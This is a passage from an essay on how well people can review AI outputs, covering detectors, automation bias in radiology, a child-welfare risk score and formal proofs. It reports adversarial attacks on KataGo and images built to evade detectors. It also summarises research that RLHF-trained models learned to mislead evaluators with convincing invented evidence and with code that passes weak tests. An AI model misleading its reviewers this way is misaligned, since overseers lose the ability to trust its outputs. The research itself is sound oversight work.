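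The fault was hard to fix. From December 2022, KataGo's training included positions with these rings, and later versions defended well against the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games, and another beat the May 2024 version in 56%, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search for each move. The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81% of games. Rebuilding the program around a transformer, a different kind of neural network, didn't remove the weakness either.

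Most of these attacks were variations on the same ring. People find them similar and about equally easy to defend against, but programs that learned to defend against one variation didn't reliably defend against the next. This is encouraging for anomaly-only review because it shows that a reviewer can be far worse than a system at its job and still recognise a whole class of its mistakes.

The KataGo result doesn't measure how well reviewers do, however. The attackers found the weakness by playing KataGo repeatedly until something worked, and ordinary games rarely contain the rings of stones that expose it. These studies didn't measure how often a person watching thousands of normal games would raise the alarm, or how often the alarm would be false. Once people understand the fault, they can also write software that looks for these rings.

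Attackers can fool detectors as well. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered pictures until the objects in them turned into coloured noise, yet a classifier still gave its original, correct answer with almost complete confidence. Detectors that used the highest class probability or the energy score flagged none of these pictures. A detector that used the Mahalanobis distance, with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged all of them, but Borji then adapted the pictures to evade it. In a small pilot, five people who were asked to name the objects found them hard to recognise. They weren't asked whether the pictures were suspicious, but presumably anyone who saw coloured noise in place of a photograph would question it.

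### When to combine a person and a detector

If people and detectors miss different things, it may be worth using both. Suppose the detector has a hit rate of 80% and the doctor 60%, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that a case goes to a specialist if either of them flags it. Write *c* for the share of the detector's misses that the doctor catches. The combined hit rate is then

H = 0.80 + 0.20 · c.

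If their misses are independent, *c* is 60%, the same as her hit rate on everything else, and together they catch 92%. But if their false alarms are also independent, the combined false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

For 10,000 images of which 50 are unfamiliar, the options compare like this:

| Who flags the image | Unfamiliar images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 30 | 498 |
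| Detector alone | 40 | 498 |
| Either one | 46 | 970 |
| Both | 24 | 25 |
| Detector alone, looser threshold | 44 | 970 |

Adding the doctor catches six more unfamiliar images and produces over 470 more false alarms. She also has to look at every image the detector passed, which is most of the work that anomaly-only review is meant to save. The last row, again based on assumed bell curves, shows that the hospital could get most of the same benefit by loosening the detector's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the detector and doctor together. To beat that, the doctor would have to catch more than about 42% of the detector's misses.

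The "both" row describes a more common arrangement, in which the detector flags images for review and the doctor decides which flags are real. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also loses 16 of the 40 unfamiliar images that the detector had found, because the doctor sees nothing wrong with them. If missing an anomaly would be serious, the doctor shouldn't be able to dismiss a flag just because the image looks normal to her.

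Everything therefore depends on *c*, and there is some reason to think it is lower than the doctor's overall hit rate. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of neural network on the images from the skin competition. All five got the same 823 images wrong, compared with about three at most expected by chance. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all five networks had got right. The dermatologists were right 66.2% of the time on the images the networks had got right, but only 29.6% of the time on those the networks had got wrong.

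These are diagnostic errors on familiar diseases, so they don't directly measure how well anyone spots unfamiliar ones. But suppose a doctor's hit rates followed the same pattern, with 66% for anomalies the detector catches and 30% for those it misses. Her overall hit rate would barely change, at about 59%, but she and the detector together would catch only 86% of the anomalies. With 970 false alarms, that is worse than loosening the detector's threshold.

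Some of the difficult images were bad photographs. The dermatologists identified 18 as blurred or otherwise too poor to diagnose. Cino and colleagues tried to detect these automatically. At one threshold, their software caught 83% of them but would also have rejected 37% of the good images. It would be reasonable to let reviewers ask for a new photograph whenever they can't make out the old one.

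People and models don't always make mistakes on the same inputs. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed data in which people and models named objects in distorted pictures. People tended to get the same pictures wrong as other people did, and their errors overlapped more with each other's than with those of almost any model. A person therefore probably adds more to a model than to another person.

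How much a human reviewer adds depends on the model and on how distorted the picture is. When distortion was severe, convolutional networks, an older and still common design, made mistakes that had little in common with people's, and under some kinds of blur and noise the overlap was close to zero. Models trained on both pictures and text made the most human-like mistakes overall. If hospitals replace older classifiers with such models, reviewers may become somewhat less useful as an independent check. This is a guess, because Xu and colleagues tested whether people and models could name an object, not whether they could flag a picture as unfamiliar.

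An organisation can measure *c* itself by mixing unfamiliar inputs that its detector has missed with ordinary cases and giving the mixture to its reviewers. Testing the reviewers on a general set of anomalies would be misleading, because the detector would already catch most of them.

### Which anomalies to leave to people

The detector should screen for stray files and images of the wrong body part, since even simple software can pick up differences this large. People can see them too, but they would have to open every file and might still not notice, like the radiologists who missed the gorilla. If a case is unfamiliar because of something in the records, such as the patient's age, a fixed rule is even better than the detector.

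Diseases that the system never learned are the hardest to assign to either people or a detector. Experts did better than ordinary classifiers but missed most of these diseases, and no one has yet fairly compared experts with a purpose-built detector. It is worth testing whether experts and the detector together do better than the detector alone with a looser threshold. The hospital should check where images came from rather than rely on people to spot realistic artificial ones by eye.

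The case for human review is strongest where a system has a blind spot that nobody has thought of yet, like the rings in Go. Checking a random sample can be enough to find one. Suppose a new kind of anomaly affects 1% of the images that the detector passes, and the doctor recognises it 60% of the time. If she looks at 500 of those images, chosen at random, she has a 95% chance of noticing at least one example. If the anomaly affects only 0.1% of them, she needs to look at about 5,000 for the same chance. Once she has found an example, the developers can try to write a rule for it, and she can look for the next blind spot.

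## Checking outputs against independent information

A system can also make mistakes on cases that look ordinary, and tests for unfamiliar inputs miss most of them. A reviewer can catch some of these mistakes if she can reach the answer another way. Take the X-ray software that reports two clear lungs for a patient who has only one. The doctor reads the patient's notes, looks at the image, and writes down what she expects before she opens the software's report. She then compares her answer with the software's and, if they differ, looks for the reason. The image may belong to another patient, the notes may contain a fact that the software never received, or the software may have detected a faint shadow that she overlooked.

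Disagreement alone doesn't justify an override. When software that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a doctor who is right 80% of the time, the software is usually right. The doctor needs to know why they differ before she can judge whether overriding the software is likely to improve the result. She would be justified if the image had another patient's name on it, but not just because a shadow looks harmless to her.

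A reviewer who forms her own view of every case uses up all the time that anomaly-only review was supposed to save, so this check makes most sense for flagged cases, random samples and high-stakes decisions. It also requires the reviewer to be able to work out the answer herself, which nobody can do for some outputs.

### The Allegheny County risk score

The best-documented example from real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff there responded when a fault gave them wrong risk scores. People call the hotline to report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, and staff decide whether to send an investigator. They know what the caller said and can look up county records, which contain hundreds of items on the family's past contact with welfare services,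 the courts and other agencies.

In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. Staff see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

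De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw with scores recalculated later. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The errors came from the tool's live database queries, some of which returned zeros where records existed, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool, the two rates would have been the same. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to open a welfare case, compared with 15% in the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Staff also investigated cases where investigation should have been mandatory at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score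 was more than 12 points too low.

They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated these cases about as often as cases correctly given the same score. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. That suggests some correction, but the researchers' later analysis includes only 41 wrongly marked cases, so the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%.

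De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records helped, because the family's history was still correct there. Many of the staff had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't test either explanation in the study, and they wonder whether staff who joined after 2016 would do as well.

Staff do not appear to have identified the fault itself. The county discovered it some time after introducing the tool. Staff may have corrected many individual scores without realising that the errors had a common cause, and a shared list of disagreements might have revealed the pattern. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line each time they overrule the AI or it overrules them. If a dozen such lines from hotline staff had mentioned that the score left out earlier reports,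 someone would probably have checked the database.

### Did staff correct the score or ignore it?

A simpler explanation for these results is that staff gave the score little weight. Suppose they judged every case from the call and the records alone, and investigated 60% of high-risk families and 30% of moderate-risk ones. Families with scores that were too low were mostly at higher risk than their scores implied, so staff would have investigated them about twice as often as other families with the same displayed score, without noticing that any score was wrong.

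One way to test this explanation is to check whether decisions changed when the tool arrived, as Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) did in a second paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory mark, staff investigated 65% before the tool arrived and 77% afterward. Among the rest, the share fell from 61% to 49%, so staff clearly didn't ignore the tool altogether.

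But once the researchers accounted for the mandatory mark, the score was on average no more closely linked to decisions than before anyone could see it. It may have had some influence on decisions about the highest-scoring cases. Staff investigated cases that should have carried the mark about equally often whether or not the tool displayed it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to families' histories in general.

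The fault also didn't affect cases at random. Among investigated cases with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had nearly three times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were evidently at higher risk than the correct score implied, and staff may have learned that from the call. The simpler explanation is therefore at least partly right. Staff had good independent information and used it, but they may not have had to resist many wrong scores, because the scores had little influence on most of their decisions.

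A tool can still be useful when people don't follow its scores closely. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool with 4,681 cases in another county. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had access to the score, although those teams didn't investigate more children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it didn't include, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances.

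It isn't clear that the Allegheny tool was better than its reviewers. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) found that in one analysis the tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than staff using it, and in another it was 2% less accurate. The paper drew no conclusion about which was better. The staff also judged every case in full rather than looking only for anomalies. The Allegheny case is good evidence for giving reviewers their own source of information, but weaker evidence that they can spot a wrong output quickly.

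### When wrong suggestions mislead radiologists

Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into the standard categories that doctors use to decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category:

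| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones instead of with none, so part of the gap is the help that right suggestions gave the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real practice. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced.

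Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made a better comparison, using a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on fewer places per second when the AI had failed to mark a cancer.

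In the same study, wrong marks on healthy breasts did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI, up from 21% without it. One possible reason is that low scores reassured them, since the AI scored each mark out of 100 and displayed any that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with marks scoring 35 and 10, which six of the ten readers wrongly flagged without the AI and only two flagged with it. Readers can also check a spot that the AI marks, but when it misses a cancer, they have no mark to show them where to look.

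False marks from an AI can still mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI, but it is based on only 30 readings. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice on mammograms in about a third of cases.

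The pull on numerical estimates is easier to measure. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* the AI's and *F* the final one, the weight that the person gave to the AI is

w = (F − I) / (A − I).

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, then *w*, the weight given to the AI's estimate, is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates alone and then again with AI at least two weeks later. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own. The AI improved accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time a wrong AI estimate replaced a correct first one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. An organisation could calculate *w* separately for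 right and wrong outputs. If the two values are similar, its reviewers are averaging the AI's estimates with their own instead of checking the AI's work.

The AI suggested a specific answer to the radiologists, who had only the mammogram to check it against. The Allegheny hotline staff got a general risk score, which they could check against the phone call and a full set of records. These differences probably explain much of the gap in results, though no study has varied them one at a time.

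### Telling reviewers how reliable an output is

Dratsch suggested displaying the AI's confidence to reduce automation bias. The breast-screening tool that Hall describes, which researchers presented at the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference, applies this idea. It sorts AI readings of mammograms into three zones: those where radiologists can rely on the AI's finding of cancer, those where they can rely on its finding of no cancer, and those where they should rely on their own judgement.

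Hall puts the tool's sensitivity at 93% in the article's summary but 95% in its text, compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unaided reading. Negative results were correct 94.6% of the time with the tool, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% with unaided reading, so a third of the mammograms cleared without AI showed cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, so someone who cleared every mammogram would be right more than 99% of the time. About half of the test cases must therefore have been cancers, and the improvement in negative results would be far smaller in a clinic.

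Specificity, the share of positive results that were correct and overall AUC did not differ significantly. The researchers want larger studies with more varied patients. Even if those go well, the tool can still confidently put a missed cancer in the "no cancer" zone, which would give the radiologist more reason than before to accept the error.

### Software that checks outputs

Software can also check an output against other information, and it already does some of these checks much better than people. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested language models on written reports of X-rays and CT and MRI scans. The models looked for findings that appeared in only one part of a report, contradictions, left-right mix-ups, wrong words, and slips such as centimetres for millimetres. Senior radiologists had already checked every report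 as part of their routine work, but 4.6% of the 95,582 reports from the main hospital still contained at least one of these errors. The best model, Qwen3, found 99% of the faulty reports, and 90% of the reports it flagged were faulty.

The researchers then compared Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 faulty reports that contained 335 errors. Qwen3 found 96% of the errors and put them in the right category. The radiologists managed 67%, 53% and 45%, in order of experience. Qwen3 took about six seconds per report, and each radiologist took about a minute. Every report in this test contained an error, so it can't show who would raise more false alarms. A radiologist who spotted an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit for it. Still, the gap is large enough that people probably shouldn't spend time proofreading reports for such errors.

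Qwen3 had only the text, so it could check only whether each report was consistent with itself. It was weaker at judging contradictions, where about a quarter of its labels were wrong. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour and writes a consistent report, a text-only checker will pass it. Catching that error requires the image, and catching a report that describes two lungs in a patient who has one requires the surgeon's notes. A model with access to those sources might do well, but this test did not measure that.

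Simple software might have exposed the Allegheny fault within days by recalculating a sample of each day's scores from the complete records and comparing them with the displayed scores. Hotline staff were well placed to notice that one family was in danger, but a program that compared thousands of records could find the same false zeros in many families' files.

### What to show reviewers first

The simplest way to protect a reviewer's independence is to hide the output until she has recorded her own answer. This matters most if a disagreement triggers a second look. Suppose the doctor, who would be right 80% of the time alone, sees the software's answers first and copies half of them without thinking. If the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 images, her disagreements catch 40 of them, instead of the 80 they would catch if she answered first. If a specialist who is right 95% of the time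 then settles the disagreements, accuracy rises from 90% to 93.4% when the doctor sees the software's answers first, and to 96.7% when she answers first, though the specialist then has 260 images to read instead of 130.

Hiding the output helps much less when the reviewer makes the final decision herself. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The AI was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw its answers from the start and 90% for those who answered first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

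On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree, people who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. If these differences are real, and all mistakes are equally serious, answering first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The study was too small to establish this precisely, but the direction makes sense because making people less influenced by wrong advice also makes them less influenced by right advice.

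People tend to keep their first answers. When the AI disagreed with radiologists who had answered first, they changed only 5% of their answers and were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with members of the public and people at the United States Military Academy, likewise found that people who had made an initial identification rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A hospital that hides the output should therefore make the second look automatic instead of leaving it to the person who has just given an answer.

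Answering first doesn't remove automation bias either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that when trainee radiologists put a mammogram in the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose a treatment plan that followed the estimate 19.4% of the time. Reviewers should therefore write down what they would do as well as what they see.

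Showing the raw inputs would let reviewers catch errors like those in Allegheny County, where the tool displayed only a score. If it had also displayed "earlier reports: 0", a reviewer looking at a thick file might have spotted the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest showing the inputs but warn that staff might have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the file. A sensible compromise is to wait until the reviewer has formed her own view, then display each important input next to a link to its source.

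Explanations are useful if they make the output easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. A link to the line in the notes that records a lung operation takes seconds to check. A heatmap is harder to use because it shows where the AI found something but not why it reached its conclusion. Pesapane advises radiologists to treat a heatmap as a prompt to look again, and warns that it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

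Correcting the system should also take no more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The need for a supervisor's approval may have had a similar effect in Allegheny County, since the little evidence of automation bias that Fogliato and colleagues found there came from cases wrongly marked as mandatory. An organisation that wants reviewers to justify their overrides could also ask them to justify a sample of the outputs they accept.

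## Judging outputs beyond the reviewer's expertise

The doctor can tell that a report of two clear lungs is wrong because she can read the surgeon's notes and knows what they imply. Someone who has to approve a long mathematical proof, or a program that would take them a month to write, often has no other way to work out the answer. They may have to judge mostly by whether the output looks right, which becomes less reliable as the system improves.

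### Why surprise loses its value

An odd-looking output is evidence of an error only if wrong outputs look odd more often than right ones do. Suppose a reviewer flags whatever looks odd to her, and let *e*, *h* and *f* again stand for the system's error rate, her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. The chance that an odd-looking output is wrong is

e·h / [e·h + (1 − e)·f].

Here are three imaginary systems:

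| System | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong ones that look odd | Right ones that look odd | Chance that an odd output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 5% | 17% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 10% | 4% |

System B differs from A only in its lower base rate of errors, but that is enough to make most of its odd-looking outputs correct. System C also exceeds the reviewer's expertise, so its mistakes are less crude and its correct answers look stranger. Looking odd still doubles the chance that one of C's outputs is wrong, but only from 2% to 4%.

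The best-known strange output from a strong system is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The game was part of a five-game match in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, placed a stone where most professionals would never have thought of playing. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, called the move "creative" and "unique", and AlphaGo won the game. Its move 167 in the same game looked to commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a chance. But AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, not its margin, so it would pick a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Some of the surprise therefore came from a difference in aims, which a reviewer can learn about in advance.

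Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo's strange moves really were bad. It responded poorly to a brilliant move by Lee while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%, then played a run of terrible moves and lost. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's odd moves would have been wrong this time. David Ormerod, another commentator, recognised the bad moves as typical of programs that use AlphaGo's search method, and knowing how such programs fail was more useful than a general sense that something looked wrong.

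*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics. A world expert in the right area could do a typical one in about a day or less. The answers are hard to guess, so grading mostly means comparing numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's. This check would not have revealed a mistake that both an expert and the model had made.

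Experts' answers to very hard questions are wrong surprisingly often. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a human review that found errors in 42% of FrontierMath, a set of 350 difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch revised 135 problems and removed 12.

A correct answer can also look wrong because its method is unfamiliar. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 AI-written proofs as wrong. Two people with mathematical training checked them and confirmed that 26 were wrong, but the other three were correct. The judge had flagged those three for leaving out a case that a longer human proof included.

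Like disagreement, then, surprise is a reason to look for a specific mistake, not to override the system straight away.

### Errors that look right

A wrong answer that looks right is hard to catch because nothing prompts the reviewer to check it. One possible cause of such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound good, the training may reward answers for sounding good.

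*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program. The researchers showed people outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it.

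The researchers used two sources of ratings for the questions: judgements of answers to this kind of task, and general preferences from a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. The table shows how many of the wrong outputs people caught:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
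|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, though the outputs were hardly more likely to be right. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which readers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Some of its wrong programs passed every test that a student wrote, whereas the earlier wrong programs typically failed the first one.

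These results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model predicting the ratings never saw the passage, so it could not tell which answer was right. The software also cut the passages so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model in the setting with general ratings, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer earned higher ratings while getting worse at the task.

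Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with people or retrain models in the other two settings. They agree that training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead. Wen's team told them that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. The experiment is good evidence that wrong answers can become more convincing when a model has little chance of being right, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect.

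Later work suggests that improving models makes their errors harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), language models checking answers were worse at spotting errors from stronger models than from weaker ones, because the stronger models carried an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through the rest of the solution. Chandra and colleagues saw something similar. Weaker models made some errors that an expert would have noticed at once, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which got 46 of the 50 problems right, made subtler errors. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question.

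People also approve failed work by agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 tasks that human annotators had marked as successes and found that eight were failures by the researchers' own guidelines.

### Checks that need less expertise than the answer

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can work out in their heads which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Most outputs don't allow such a decisive check, so a reviewer needs to know what each available check would miss.

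In physics and engineering, she can start with units and limiting cases. Suppose a model is asked how long a pendulum of length *L* takes to swing back and forth in a lift that accelerates upward at a rate *a*, and gives

T = 2π√(L / (g − a)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The units are fine, because the formula gives a time in seconds. In a lift at rest, *a* is 0 and the formula becomes the one in textbooks. But in a lift that is falling freely, *a* is −g and the pendulum shouldn't swing at all, so *T* should be infinite. The formula gives an ordinary number instead, because *g* − *a* should have been *g* + *a*. A reviewer could find this error without being able to derive the formula.

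*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan et al., 2026) found that models' wrong answers to condensed matter physics problems sometimes violate fundamental symmetries or scale in physically impossible ways. Checking units and special cases can catch such errors, but it misses any error that leaves the units right and disappears in the special cases the reviewer tries.

Reviewers need even less knowledge to check whether an output is consistent with itself. This check catches a total that doesn't match its parts or a conclusion that contradicts its argument, but it misses an early mistake that the rest of the output is consistent with, which is the kind stronger models tend to make.

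A reviewer can also try cases for which she already knows the answer. If the output is a program, she can run it, which catches crashes and wrong results she might miss when reading the code. A few tests aren't enough, though. If a bug affects 5% of inputs, five random tests have only a 23% chance of exposing it. The problems that Wen and colleagues used come with 34 tests on average, which would have an 83% chance. People tend to pick simple inputs, so their own tests probably do worse than random ones. Even a program that passes every test may solve a different problem from the one its user meant.

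A reviewer can catch invented references and altered quotations by opening an output's cited sources. This check is less useful against selective quotation. In Wen's study, the model sometimes defended a wrong answer with real sentences from the passage, which might reassure a reader who looked them up. The reviewer also can't tell from the cited sources what the model left out.

### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

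Mathematicians have a much stronger check in formal proof. People or AI systems write a theorem and every step of its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. Reviewers can then know that the argument is valid without understanding it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in eleven days in August 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Mathematicians proved it in the 1990s, but not in a form that a computer could check. The Lean version contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

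A reviewer couldn't follow all 13 million lines of the proof, but she only has to confirm that the line stating the theorem means what mathematicians mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. If that line had mistakenly covered only *n* = 3, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a far easier theorem. She can ignore the thousands of intermediate statements, because a badly worded one might waste the agents' time but couldn't make the kernel accept a false conclusion.

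Most new theorems are harder to state. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much people would have to read to confirm ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs were 379 times as long as the statements, which came to only 55.6 kilobytes. But the statements included 218 custom definitions in place of those in Lean's shared library, and a reader has to compare each custom definition with the standard meaning.

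One of the ten results is a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Its statement is 223 lines long and has 22 such definitions, so checking it takes someone who specialises in that area of mathematics and can read Lean. OpenAI's files listed the whole collection as reviewed by AI agents. Four weeks later, mathematicians were still arguing over whether the counterexample met one of the conjecture's conditions. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) then examined 18 assessments of the ten results. They found that no confirmed substantive error remained in any main result, and they report separate confirmation that Connes's conjecture is false.

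The kernel can't detect a statement that fails to mean what its writer intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns of unusual definitions, missing assumptions and conditions that nothing can meet. A statement with impossible conditions is true but empty, like the claim that all of a hospital's patients over the age of 200 recovered. The order of the wording can also change the meaning. Kallel and El Louadi cite an earlier formal proof about how densely equal spheres can fill space. It showed that the density inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + c/r, but it allowed a different *c* for each arrangement of spheres, while the intended claim has a single *c* for all of them.

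Some projects now treat reading the formal statement as a separate task from checking the proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) keeps the main statements apart from the proofs and puts an explanation beside each one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for an AI audit, which suggest testing definitions on special cases and looking for a simpler proof or disproof. If a famous theorem has a two-line proof in Lean, the formal statement probably doesn't match the theorem.

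A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written explanation is correct. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the Lean version took a further 17 hours, and OpenAI says the result establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem. To check that claim, a reader has to compare the Lean theorem with those two statements. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that some steps in the Lean proof differ from those in the written paper. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in Lean uses five. The theorem stands, but the kernel has not checked the paper's version of that step.

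Bastounis and colleagues also give a simpler example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean's kernel accepted. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might have believed the original argument. Substituting *x* = 0 would have exposed the mistake, since the expression then equals 1 and the faulty factors give −1.

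### Decisions without a certificate

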